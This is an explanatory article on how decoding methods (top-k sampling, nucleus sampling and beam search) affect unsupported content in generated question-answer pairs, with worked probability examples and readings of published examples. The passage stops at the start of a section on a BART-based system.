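# Unsupported Content in Generated Questions and Answers: Top-k Sampling Compared with Beam Search

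## What counts as unsupported content, and how the two methods choose words

Automatic question generation uses a computer to write questions about a text, often with their answers. Developers use the results for reading tests, lists of frequently asked questions and training data for question-answering systems. Language models now generate most of these questions, and they sometimes include a person, place or event that the text does not contain. How often this happens depends partly on the decoding method, the rule that turns the model's word probabilities into text. Two common methods are top-k sampling, which draws each word at random from a shortlist, and beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole.

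A passage on printing in Yuan China mentions a Taoist text bearing the name of Töregene Khatun, Ögedei's wife, as one of the first printed works that the Mongols sponsored. Given this passage and the target answer "Töregene Khatun", a model produced a question beginning "Who was the Mongol ruler whose name was inscribed on". The passage identifies her only as Ögedei's wife, not as a ruler. In *QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024), three annotators scored this question and 2,999 others, from 14 model set-ups and from human writers, on seven scales from 1 to 3. The question got full marks for fluency, clarity, conciseness and relevance, but the lowest possible mark for consistency with the passage.

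Töregene ruled the Mongol Empire as regent from 1241 to 1246, so the question is historically accurate even though it contains information that isn't in its passage.

### Faithfulness and factuality

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source, meaning the passage, document or image it is supposed to be about. It is factual if it agrees with the world, whatever the source contains. Unsupported content, usually called hallucination in the literature, is anything in the output that the source neither states nor implies. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness and leaves factuality out of the definition. Much recent work does the same. For example, the automatic judge in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) is instructed to count an unsupported claim as unfaithful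 even if it might be true.

Unsupported additions that happen to be true, like the regent, seem to have been rare in older systems. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) examined one-sentence news summaries by models of the time and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. When a summary added something that was not in the article, the addition was wrong over 90% of the time. Pretrained models had the largest share of correct additions, so the 90% figure is probably too high for current models.

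Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither confirm nor refute, such as a sentence about vaccine trials in China in the summary of an article that never mentions China. The Mongol ruler is extrinsic by this definition, because a khan's wife may or may not have ruled. But the distinction is hard to apply in practice, even with the passage at hand, and the QGEval annotators gave the question the score that their guidelines reserve for contradictions and logical errors.

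"Extrinsic" and "intrinsic" have since acquired a second meaning. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, call an output extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the model's training data and intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input. Their intrinsic category includes content that the input neither supports nor contradicts, so the Mongol ruler would be intrinsic. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, keeps the older usage, while Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, apply the word "hallucination" to factual errors, contradictions and fabrications. The 2022 sense is more useful for questions about a passage because it separates contradicting the passage from adding to it.

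### How a question can be wrong

All these definitions suit statements, but a question's unsupported content is in what it presupposes. "Who was arrested?" takes for granted that somebody was arrested, but makes no claim that a reader could mark as false. *CREPE* (2022), a benchmark of real users' questions that rest on false assumptions, describes such content as backgrounded, meaning that the speaker treats it as common knowledge. When the presupposition is false, the question has no direct answer, and the adequate reply is to say that nobody was arrested. A judge that looks for unsupported factual claims, like the one in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, may therefore find none in a question until somebody rewrites its presuppositions as statements.

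A QA pair, that is, a generated question together with its generated or extracted answer, can fail against its source in four ways.

1. The question contains an invented entity. Ji and colleagues give a case from a dialogue system whose source held only a hotel's name and price range; the output placed the hotel "in san diego". "How expensive is the Pickwick Hotel in San Diego?" would carry the same invention.
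2. The question rests on an unsupported premise, though every name in it may come from the source. In one QGEval passage Barack Obama stays away from Kenya in 2013 because President Kenyatta and his deputy, William Ruto, face trial dates at the International Criminal Court. The model asked why Kenyatta and Ruto had not visited the United States that year. Kenyatta had indeed not been there as president, but the passage has nothing on Ruto's travels, and the trial dates explain Obama's absence, not theirs.
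3. The source cannot answer the question. From a passage on the combined wealth of the 400 richest Americans, a model produced "According to PolitiFact, who are the richest Americans?" The passage names none of them.
4. The answer is absent from the source or does not fit the question. For "How many men did Duquesne send to relieve Saint-Pierre?" the paired answer was 40. That is the size of a company sent by the other side; the French commander in the passage led 500. The annotators gave this pair full marks on every scale except the fit between question and answer.

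These failures overlap. The Mongol ruler is an unsupported premise, and it also lowered the question's answerability score to 1.33. But the PolitiFact question is unanswerable without inventing anything, so a study that counts unanswerable questions measures more than unsupported content. A system's design also affects which failures can occur. In *Generating Question-Answer Hierarchies*, Krishna and Iyyer (2019) had their program copy each answer from the passage, so no answer could be absent from it, but they still found questions that were answered by a different part of the passage or not answered in it at all.

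Fu and colleagues checked a pilot sample of 100 questions by hand and found errors in 42. The most common error was a mismatch between the question and the answer the model had been told to aim at, which affected about 20 questions. Eight asked for information beyond the passage, and 2 contradicted it. *ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 46.4% of 300 questions, and mismatched answers were again the most common problem. Those 300 questions came from the QGEval collection, so the later date does not mean the models were newer. They range from BART, with 140 million parameters, to the GPT-4 of late 2023, whose questions scored about as well as human ones.

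Counts made by a model instead of people need more caution. In the same 2026 work, LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, gave the top answerability score to 83.7% of the questions that people had rated low on answerability. GPT-4o did much better on a separate test, correctly classifying questions as answerable or unanswerable 84.9% of the time.

### From probabilities to words

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken in the light of those before it. When the model writes about a source *s*, the source is part of what every step takes into account:

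P(y₁ … yₙ | s) = P(y₁ | s) × P(y₂ | s, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | s, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

A program may put the passage and the desired answer in the prompt before the question, or mark the answer inside the passage, as Krishna and Iyyer did. Either way, this input only shifts the token probabilities. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a name that occurs nowhere in the passage always remains possible.

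Suppose the question so far reads "Who was the", and the model gives "wife" a probability of 0.40, "Mongol" 0.35, "woman" 0.15 and all other tokens together 0.10 (the numbers are made up). The decoding method uses these probabilities to choose the next token.

### Top-k sampling

Top-k sampling works on one token at a time.

1. Rank all tokens by probability.
2. Cut the list after the first k.
3. Rescale the survivors by dividing each probability by their total, so that they again sum to one.
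4. Draw one token at random with these new probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat until the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

With k = 3, the three words kept in the example have a combined probability of 0.90. After rescaling, "wife" has a probability of 0.44, "Mongol" 0.39 and "woman" 0.17, so another run may well start a different question.

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, introduced top-k sampling for models that wrote stories from a short prompt, with k set to 10. They reported that beam search tended to produce short, generic sentences and to repeat common phrases from the training set. Sampling from the full vocabulary occasionally picked a very unlikely word, a kind of mistake the model had never seen in training. Sampling from only the k most likely words was a compromise between the two. But it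 was a compromise for fiction, where there is no source passage to be faithful to and an unexpected name can improve the story.

Fan and colleagues also tuned the temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the probabilities and values above 1 flatten them. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 to about 0.67 and 0.33. Temperature never changes the ranking, so top-k sampling shortlists the same tokens at any temperature and only their probabilities differ.

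The number of sensible next tokens varies from step to step, but k is fixed. When only one token makes sense, a k of 10 still keeps nine others, and rescaling raises their chances. When hundreds make sense, the same k excludes most of them and the text becomes bland. To address this, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2020) proposes nucleus, or top-p, sampling, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p, then rescales and draws as before. With p = 0.7, the example keeps "wife" and "Mongol", which total 0.75. If "wife" alone had a probability of 0.90, it would be the only candidate.

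Holtzman and colleagues tested the methods by having GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue web pages, and judged nucleus sampling the best available method for long text. They distinguished this open-ended writing from directed generation, such as translation or summarization, where the input largely determines the output and beam search was the usual choice. Question generation lies somewhere between the two, because the passage limits what a question can assume but allows many good questions.

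### Beam search

Beam search compares whole stretches of text. Its main setting is the beam size B, the number of partial texts that it carries along. (Some papers write the beam size as k, which has nothing to do with the k of top-k sampling.)

1. Extend each partial text by its possible next tokens. Only the B best continuations of each can matter, so after the opening step there are at most B × B candidates.
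2. Score each candidate by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. This ranks the texts exactly as multiplying the probabilities would, and avoids very small numbers.
3. Keep the B candidates with the highest scores and drop the rest.
4. Repeat until a stopping rule applies.
5. Normalise the finished texts for length, usually by dividing each score by the number of tokens, and return the best.

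In the example, beam search with B = 2 keeps "wife" and "Mongol" after the first step. Suppose "of" follows "wife" with probability 0.6, "ruler" follows "Mongol" with probability 0.8, and every other continuation is much less probable. "Mongol ruler" then has a total probability of 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28, or –1.27 as a sum of natural logarithms, and ranks above "wife of" at 0.24, or –1.43. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, would have chosen "wife" and missed the more probable pair. It is equivalent to beam search with B = 1 and to top-k sampling with k = 1.

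Beam search programs don't all use the same stopping rule. According to *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022), widely used software stops as soon as B texts are complete, returns the best of them and discards everything unfinished. *A Generalized Formalism of Auto-Regressive Decoding for Speech Processing* (2026) mentions another option, stopping when the first end token appears among the candidates. Two programs with the same model and B can therefore return different questions.

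Length normalisation is needed because each added token can only lower the summed log-probability. A question of 8 tokens averaging –0.5 scores –4.0, which beats the –4.8 of a 12-token question averaging –0.4. Dividing by length makes the longer question win. Without a correction like this, the bias towards short text can be extreme. When Holtzman and colleagues raised the beam size to 64 or more, GPT-2 tended to stop immediately after the text it was supposed to continue.

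Beam search is an approximation even with a large beam, since there are too many possible texts to score them all. It involves no chance, so the same model, source and settings give the same result each time. Krishna and Iyyer used both methods, taking three candidate questions for each answer from beam search with B = 3 and ten more from top-k sampling with k = 10. Neither method compares the chosen words with the passage. An invented name gets into a question under top-k sampling when it is drawn at random, and under beam search when the text containing it scores higher than competing texts.

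## Theory: what the probabilities predict about each method's errors

Both methods' errors come from the model's probabilities and how each method uses them. Some of these errors can be predicted with simple arithmetic. The worked cases again use made-up numbers.

### One draw at a name or a date

Suppose a passage says a bridge opened in 1932, and the model has generated "Who designed the bridge that opened in" so far. Any year would be grammatical next. Suppose the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.70, nine other years 0.03 each, and everything else 0.03 in total. Top-k sampling with k = 10 keeps the ten years, which total 0.97, and draws a wrong one with probability 0.27 / 0.97, or about 28%. Greedy decoding picks 1932. Beam search almost certainly does too, because a question with another year could only score higher if the rest of it were more than 23 times as probable as the rest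 of the question with 1932.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, put this risk in general form. If *c* is the source plus the text so far, and H is the set of tokens that would be unsupported at that point, then the chance that one random draw is unsupported is the total probability of those tokens:

P(unsupported) = Σ p(v | c), summed over every token v in H

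Under top-k sampling, the sum covers only the shortlisted tokens, using their rescaled probabilities. The sum is large where many words would fit the grammar but the source supports only one, as is usual with names, dates, places and numbers. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) found more mixed-up and invented names under nucleus sampling than under greedy decoding, which they attribute to this kind of randomness.

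The formula is hard to apply because nobody has a list of the unsupported tokens at every step. Xiao and Wang therefore looked at entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. In captions from four image-captioning models, at most 3% of the verbs generated at the lowest entropy level were wrong for the image, compared with 22% to 44% at the highest level. But entropy is only a rough guide, because it is also high when a model splits its probability between "which" and "what", even though neither word adds unsupported content.

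A wrong draw also affects later tokens. If the program draws 1942, the model conditions every later token on a bridge that opened in 1942, and "during the war" becomes a likely continuation, so one bad draw can produce two unsupported details. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show an extreme form of this with a model that predicts each word from the four before it. Once sampling picked a word that had never followed those four in training, the model had no data for the new context, and its text turned into nonsense. Neural models handle unfamiliar contexts much better, so they are more likely to continue fluently from the wrong year, which makes the error harder to notice.

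### Small risks over a whole question

At most steps the model is far more certain than it was about the year. Take a step where the best token has a probability of 0.97, the next nine share 0.02, and the rest of the vocabulary shares 0.01. With k = 10, the shortlist totals 0.99. After rescaling, the chance of leaving the best token is 0.02 / 0.99, or about 2%. If a question has 12 such steps, the chance of at least one departure is

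1 – (0.97 / 0.99)¹² ≈ 0.22

Sampling from the full vocabulary would give 1 – 0.97¹², or about 31%, so the shortlist helps, though not by much.

The 22% is an upper bound on the error that sampling adds. A question with no departures is the greedy question, so if that question is faithful, every unfaithful sample must contain at least one departure. Many departures are harmless, such as replacing "what" with "which", or "built" with "constructed". If unsupported words account for a tenth of the alternatives' probability, the risk over 12 steps falls to about 2.4%. Replacing one of the 12 steps with the bridge's year raises the risk to about 29%, almost all of it from the year. The theory therefore predicts that errors cluster at a few uncertain steps.

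When the most likely token has a probability of at least 0.95, nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 always chooses it. This removes the small risk of sampling a wrong token, but it also excludes good alternatives. Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 when a document begins with "Donald", so nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 can never produce "Duck" as the next word.

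For the bridge's year, however, nucleus sampling keeps the same ten candidates as top-k sampling and therefore has the same 28% risk. The year 1932 and eight alternatives have a total probability of 0.94, which is below the threshold, so nucleus sampling also includes a ninth alternative.

A temperature below 1 reduces both risks. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling. The chance of a wrong year then falls from 28% to 1.6%. The chance of any departure over 12 confident steps falls from 22% to less than 0.1%, if the nine alternatives at each step share their combined probability of 0.02 equally.

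### When the most probable question is unsupported

All of this assumes that the most probable text is faithful, but it may not be. Suppose a passage describes a flood and gives the date the river burst its banks, but doesn't mention casualties. The model gives the stock question "How many people died in the flood?" a probability of 0.40, and gives four differently worded questions about the date 0.15 each. Supported questions therefore have a total probability of 0.60, but the most probable single question assumes that people died.

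A search that always found the most probable text would return the unsupported question every time, while sampling whole questions according to their probabilities would return it 40% of the time.

The supported questions lose because they split their probability between several wordings. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" but "U.S. of A." a lower one, because most of the probability for the right answer goes to more common spellings. They add that free generation is likely to give a valid answer as long as most of the probability is on valid strings. This is true of sampling, but an ideal search can return an invalid string however little probability the invalid strings have in total.

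If an unsupported question has probability ε and N supported questions share the rest equally, an ideal search returns the unsupported one when ε > (1 – ε) / N, or equivalently when ε > 1 / (N + 1). With four supported questions, the threshold is 20%. With 98, it is about 1%, so a stock question with probability 0.02 is more probable than any of the supported questions, which have probability 0.01 each. The ideal search then returns the unsupported question every time, while sampling returns it 2% of the time.

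The reverse can happen too. If one supported question has probability 0.40 and sixty unsupported ones have 0.01 each, the ideal search is always right and sampling is wrong 60% of the time. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives the general rule that even a small amount of bad text makes search fail if it has little variety, while highly varied bad text makes sampling fail. Both can happen even when the model is well trained. In the paper's first example, a fraction of the training data consists of ten bad outputs. If the good outputs are 20 equally likely translations, a perfect model's most probable output is good as long as that fraction stays below one third. If they are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely abstracts for a scientific paper, one bad example in a trillion is enough to make a bad output the most probable, though sampling would produce a bad output only about once in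 a trillion draws.

Their second example is a set of good 100-word stories where each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. A sampled story contains ten errors on average, and about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The most probable story has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Invented dates resemble these spelling errors because there are many ways to get a date wrong. Stock questions are more like the ten bad outputs.

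The settings that protect against wrong dates therefore make the flood case worse. Suppose each of the five flood questions begins with a different word, and that word determines the rest of the question. Top-k sampling with k of 5 or more then returns the unsupported question 40% of the time. The rate rises to 57% with k = 3 and to 100% with k = 1. If k stays at 5 or more but the temperature is lowered to 0.5, the rate is 64%.

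A wider search can also do harm. Suppose instead that all four supported questions begin with "When" and then diverge. Greedy decoding chooses "When" (0.60) over "How" (0.40) and ends with a supported question. Beam search with B = 2 keeps both words. At the next step, the four "When" questions have probability 0.15 each and "How many" still has 0.40, so beam search returns the unsupported question. Length normalisation would change the result only if a supported question had more than twice as many tokens as the unsupported one.

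Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, conclude from similar reasoning that the most probable output is the wrong target. They drew 1,000 translations per sentence from several translation models. On sentences like those in the training data, the distinct translations covered on average only 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. They argue that when probability is spread this thinly, the top-ranked output is nearly arbitrary. They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which returns the output that is most similar on average to everything the model might produce. In the flood case, if the date questions have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.2 to the stock question, each date question averages 0.59 and the stock question 0.52, so the method returns a supported question. But this works only because the supported questions together have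 most of the probability. If questions about casualties had most of it, the same rule would return one of those.

### Why stock questions score well

A question such as "How many people died?" suits many passages, so it is common in training data. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, suggest that when a model is uncertain how to continue, it produces text that was frequent in training, regardless of the source. They measured the entropy of BART, a summarization model, at each token of 500 human-labeled news summaries. Entropy averaged 3.1 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.4 at supported tokens. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model could also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to frequent phrases.

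In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) prove a result that shows how the fallback could arise. They were studying models that solve mathematics problems, where restating a known fact is easy and finding the next step of a proof is hard, but the same arithmetic applies to questions. Suppose that for every training passage the writer asked a stock question 10% of the time and a question specific to that passage 90% of the time, and that the model can't tell which of 20 specific questions belongs to the passage. Training then leads it to give the stock question a probability of 0.10 and each specific question 0.90 / 20, or 0.045. The stock question becomes the most probable, though writers chose it only 10% of the time. With these figures, this happens whenever the model can't tell apart ten or more specific questions.

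Sampling also fails with such a model, which has learned too little about the source. It returns the stock question 10% of the time, the right specific question 4.5% of the time, and one of various questions that belong to other passages 85.5% of the time. Beam search fails by repeating one generic question, though that question at least suits many passages.

### Why beams share wording

Developers often want several questions per passage, and beam search can return all B of its finished texts instead of only the best. These texts tend to be near-copies because the scoring doesn't reward a text for being different. Suppose that B = 3, and that one partial question has a probability of 0.50 and the next best has 0.10. The first question's three best continuations have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives totals of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The second question reaches only 0.09 even if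 its best continuation has a probability of 0.9. The program therefore keeps three texts that all begin with the first partial question, and it can't return to the other openings it has discarded.

If the beams' shared opening contains an unsupported premise, all the returned questions contain it. With separate samples, an error in one doesn't carry over to the others. When the model generates the bridge's year, ten independent draws have a 96% chance of including at least one wrong year, but they are almost certain to include at least one right one. A developer who can recognise the correct samples may therefore prefer ten samples with some errors to three beams that are all right or all wrong.

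### How repetition feeds itself

Within a single output, high-probability text tends to repeat. Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that in GPT-2 a phrase such as "I don't know" becomes more probable each time it occurs. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by feeding a 750-million-parameter model sentences repeated up to 100 times. After one occurrence, more than 90% of the tokens in the sentence were more probable than they had been the first time. The probabilities kept rising and then levelled off. They rose faster for sentences that were probable to begin with, and soon came close to 1. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports a similar effect in larger models, where repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

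Beam search and greedy decoding are vulnerable at both stages. They choose probable sentences, which tend most strongly to recur, and once repetition is the most probable continuation, they choose it every time. Sampling starts from less probable sentences and can leave the loop by chance. If a loop is 12 tokens long and each step has a 2% chance of departure, sampling has the 22% chance from the earlier calculation of leaving in each round, and the loop lasts for fewer than four further rounds on average. But repetition makes further repetition more probable, and once each token has a probability of 0.999 after rescaling, the average is more than 80 rounds.

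In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) worked out when a model can no longer escape a repetition loop. Under nucleus sampling with p above 0.5, a step has no exit once the repeated token's probability reaches p, because that token is then the only candidate. If this happens at every step from some point on, the loop never ends. In tests on eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, 71% to 100% of the repeated texts had no exit at p = 0.9 throughout the last ten repetitions measured. Sampling from the full vocabulary always leaves an exit, and so does top-k sampling alone if k is at least 2. Many programs apply top-k before nucleus sampling, which can close an exit that nucleus sampling alone would leave open. For example, a repeated token with probability 0.89 is below a threshold of 0.9, but if the probabilities of the top k tokens total 0.98, rescaling raises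 it to 0.91.

In practice, a very small chance of leaving a loop is little better than none. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, write 360 structured outputs such as tables and lists. With the recommended settings, 59 outputs looped until they reached the length limit. With no truncation at the same temperature, 53 still did.

One question is usually too short for a loop of this kind. Loops are more likely when a program requests fifty QA pairs in a single structured output, because Chen and Wang found them mainly in structured text. A loop is also a different failure from unsupported content, since repeating a faithful question adds nothing false. However, a program that counts errors may count fifty copies of one unsupported question as fifty errors.

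The cause of repetition is still disputed. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two rival explanations, repetition in the training text and copying circuits that form inside the network, and finds that nobody has compared them across a broad range of independently trained models. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) cites evidence that models fall back on repetition when uncertain, that small models do so more often, and that larger ones are more likely to hallucinate instead. If so, a study of small models may overstate repetition and understate hallucination in larger ones.

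### Where the theory stops

The flood case used an ideal search, but real beam search is far from ideal. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation for each of 2,169 English sentences. They could do this because adding words never raises a text's probability, so the program can abandon any partial text that is already less probable than the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search with B = 10 missed the most probable translation 57.7% of the time, which made its output much better. It scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 2.1 for the exact search.

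The cause is the bias towards short text. A 12-token question with an average token probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about 0.00024, so an immediate end token with a probability of 0.001 is more likely. In a test on about half of the sentences, length normalisation removed this bias, but the exact search still scored 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search with B = 10, so a better search for probable text does not necessarily find better text.

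Larger models have the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues found that the most probable response of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model without instruction training, was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures for two versions trained to follow instructions were 16% and 7.7%. Most of the prompts for which the original model's most probable response was not empty asked for a single fact. Question generation with a fixed target answer should have this problem less often than open-ended writing, because the probability is spread over fewer outputs.

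Truncation helps because a model's low probabilities are unreliable, not for the reason the sampling calculation suggests. If the probabilities were exactly right, cutting off the unlikely tokens would only remove legitimate variety. But the training loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to a word that then occurs, so models learn to give a little probability to every word. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as the true distribution mixed with a nearly uniform one, and truncation as an attempt to undo the mixing.

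In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove a condition under which discarding low-probability tokens removes every impossible one. Suppose the model never underestimates the logarithm of any token's true probability by more than δ. A token that should have probability zero can then receive only the probability that the model has failed to give to the others, which is at most 1 – e^(–δ). A program that discards every token at or below this value never draws an impossible one. But with δ = 0.1, the cut-off has to be about 0.095, which would remove all nine wrong years in the bridge example and many good words elsewhere. In the 0.97 case, top-k sampling keeps tokens with a probability of about 0.002, and δ would also have to be about 0.002 to guarantee that none of them is impossible. Finlayson and colleagues also show that no threshold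 can remove a bad token and keep a good one when the bad token has the higher probability. This can happen because a model's internal representation is much smaller than its vocabulary and so can't express every pattern of probabilities.

Even a perfect guarantee would cover only how closely the model matches human writing, not whether the passage supports the output. The "true" probability in these proofs is the frequency with which people write a word in a given context. If the people who wrote the training questions sometimes assumed things that the passage didn't state, a perfectly trained model will do so equally often. *Surface Form Competition* makes the related point that language models learn only what people are likely to write. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, likewise notes that a high probability may come from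 a familiar pattern rather than certainty about facts. The general bounds on hallucination in the same work have no term for the decoding method, so they can't be used to determine which method is safer.

### Predictions that data can test

The calculations predict what each method's errors should look like, but not which method produces more unsupported content overall. That depends on how often a model's most probable question is faithful, which has to be measured.

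1. Raising k or the temperature should add unsupported names, dates and numbers more than other kinds of error, and the details should change from one run to the next.
2. Beam search's errors should recur. The same unsupported premise should appear in several candidates for one passage, and similar stock questions should appear for many different passages.
3. Some unsupported questions should have a higher probability under the model than supported questions about the same passage. If researchers find almost none, the flood case is a curiosity and beam search should nearly always be the more faithful method.
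4. Lowering the temperature should reduce unsupported content only until it reaches the level of greedy decoding. In passages like the one about the flood, it should increase it.
5. A wider beam should not make questions steadily more faithful, because it finds probable stock questions as readily as probable supported ones.
6. The gap between the methods should shrink as models improve. A model that gives the bridge's correct year 0.99 instead of 0.70 has a risk of at most 1% at that step, whichever method chooses the token.

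## Examples: generated questions and answers read against their sources

Papers on question generation usually print a few outputs next to their source passages. A single output can prove that a method can make a certain kind of error, and a close reading often shows how the error came about. Such examples can't show how common the error is, because authors tend to choose ones that illustrate a point. Authors also shorten some passages, so a detail that looks invented may come from the missing part. The examples here date from 2019 and 2020, and the models used have at most about 400 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards.

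### One false premise in three beams

Krishna and Iyyer built a program that turns an article into a list of QA pairs, with specific questions grouped under general ones. It treats every sentence, name and number in a paragraph as a possible answer. For each answer, a small neural network generates 13 candidate questions, three by beam search and ten by top-k sampling. The network had no general pretraining and learned only from about 258,000 questions in three reading-comprehension datasets.

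Krishna and Iyyer added sampling because the questions from beam search were often generic. But the sampled questions were often irrelevant, so their program deletes any candidate question that contains a noun or name missing from the passage. This fits the theory that sampling introduces unsupported names, though Krishna and Iyyer don't report how many candidates the rule removed.

The paper's only side-by-side example suggests the opposite. The source sentence is about a man named Dodds, who enlisted in the US army in 1942 and was an anti-aircraft gunner in the Second World War.

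| Beam search | Top-k sampling |
|---|---|
| In what year did the US army take place? | What year was he enlisted? |
| In what year did the US army take over? | When did he go to war? |
| In what year did the US army take place in the US? | When did he play as anti aircraft? |

All three beam search questions rest on an unsupported premise. "Take over" presupposes that the army seized control of something, and "take place" treats the army as an event. Every name in the questions comes from the source sentence, so a search for names missing from the source would not catch the error. The questions also share their first eight words. After "In what year did the US army take", few continuations produce a question about Dodds, and none of the remaining candidates had a different opening. The theory predicts this kind of repeated error.

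The sampled questions are better but still flawed. The source sentence supports the question about enlistment. It nearly supports the one about going to war, although a man who enlists in 1942 may not reach the war until later. The last question is the only clear failure of the three, because it has Dodds "play" as something that isn't a role.

Krishna and Iyyer chose this example to show that beam search produces repetitive questions, so it probably exaggerates the contrast. They also print only three sampled questions, though the program draws ten per answer, and don't explain how they picked those three.

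### Counts that pool the two methods

Krishna and Iyyer used a separate question-answering model to try to answer every candidate question from the passage. It marked 39.3% of the non-duplicate candidates as unanswerable, counting both methods together. Sampling supplied ten of every 13 candidates, so its own rate, ignoring duplicates, could be as low as 21% (if every beam-search question was unanswerable) or as high as 51% (if none was). The beam-search rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

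The program selected a sampled question 49.5% of the time, even though its selection rule favours beam search. When several candidates survive the filters, the program usually keeps the most probable one, and Krishna and Iyyer report that sampled questions were always less probable than beam questions. Under that rule, a sampled question can be selected only if the filters have removed all three beam questions. It therefore seems that beam search often produced no usable question for a given answer.

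The 49.5% figure can't be converted into an error rate for either method. When the program generates questions about specific details of a whole sentence, it keeps up to ten, which can include both sampled and beam-search questions. The filters also remove questions that are generic or repeat a noun, and neither fault is unsupported content.

### Errors that survived the filters

Crowd workers then compared 200 of the surviving questions with their paragraphs and judged that the paragraph contained the answer in 78.7% of cases. Human-written questions scored only 83.3%, but they came from a dataset whose question writers hadn't seen the passage.

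Krishna and Iyyer print several complete outputs of the program, without marking which decoding method produced each question. They contain all the failure types except a clearly invented entity:

- **Unsupported premise.** A passage on the swimmer Michael Phelps describes his win over Milorad Cavic by a hundredth of a second. One question asks "Why was he lost?", apparently meaning why he lost. The paired answer is part of a remark that Cavic made before the race.
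- **Question the source cannot answer.** Orson Welles and John Houseman broke with the Federal Theatre Project in 1937 and founded the Mercury Theatre. The program asked when the Federal Theatre Project was founded and answered 1937. The passage gives no founding date for it, and the real date is 1935.
- **Answer that does not fit.** The program asked how old the musician Paul Weston was when he was born, and answered "two". In the passage, two is his age when the family moved to another town.

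Another question in the Welles output is why the Federal Theatre had that name. The generated answer is that a magazine called *The American Mercury* inspired it, but the passage gives that as the origin of the Mercury Theatre's name. The program has connected the names wrongly, and a noun filter can't detect the error because all the names are in the source.

One question names "Deathwise Inc", but its source passage mentions Deathwish Inc. The program may have invented the name, or it may only be a typing error in the figure, which also has "the bad" for "the band" in an answer that the program copied from the passage. The program could still output an invented name, because it sometimes ignores its filters one by one when no candidate passes them all.

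The question-answering model picked the answers from the passage, so the wrong ones aren't evidence about decoding. Krishna and Iyyer found that this model sometimes swaps two names. For a question about who was born in New Haven, it returned the parents of the people born there.

The examples may also understate beam search's tendency to produce stock questions. Before training, Krishna and Iyyer removed a few very generic questions, such as "what happened in this article?", and kept at most ten copies of any very common question, such as "where was he born?". In a revised system, they also blacklisted some question templates, such as what happened in a given year, because they were unusually common. Models seem to produce frequent questions like these when they are uncertain, so a model trained on unedited data would probably have produced more of them.

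The revised system used GPT-2 small, a pretrained model, and replaced both beam search and top-k sampling with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Krishna and Iyyer wrote that the questions were now good enough to make generating extra candidates unnecessary. They changed the model and the decoding method together, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone.

### One fact asked five ways

Beam search can look much safer with a pretrained model. In *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2020) trained a 406-million-parameter BART model to generate both questions and answers. They used top-k sampling with an extra cutoff, keeping the 20 most probable tokens and then applying nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 to those.

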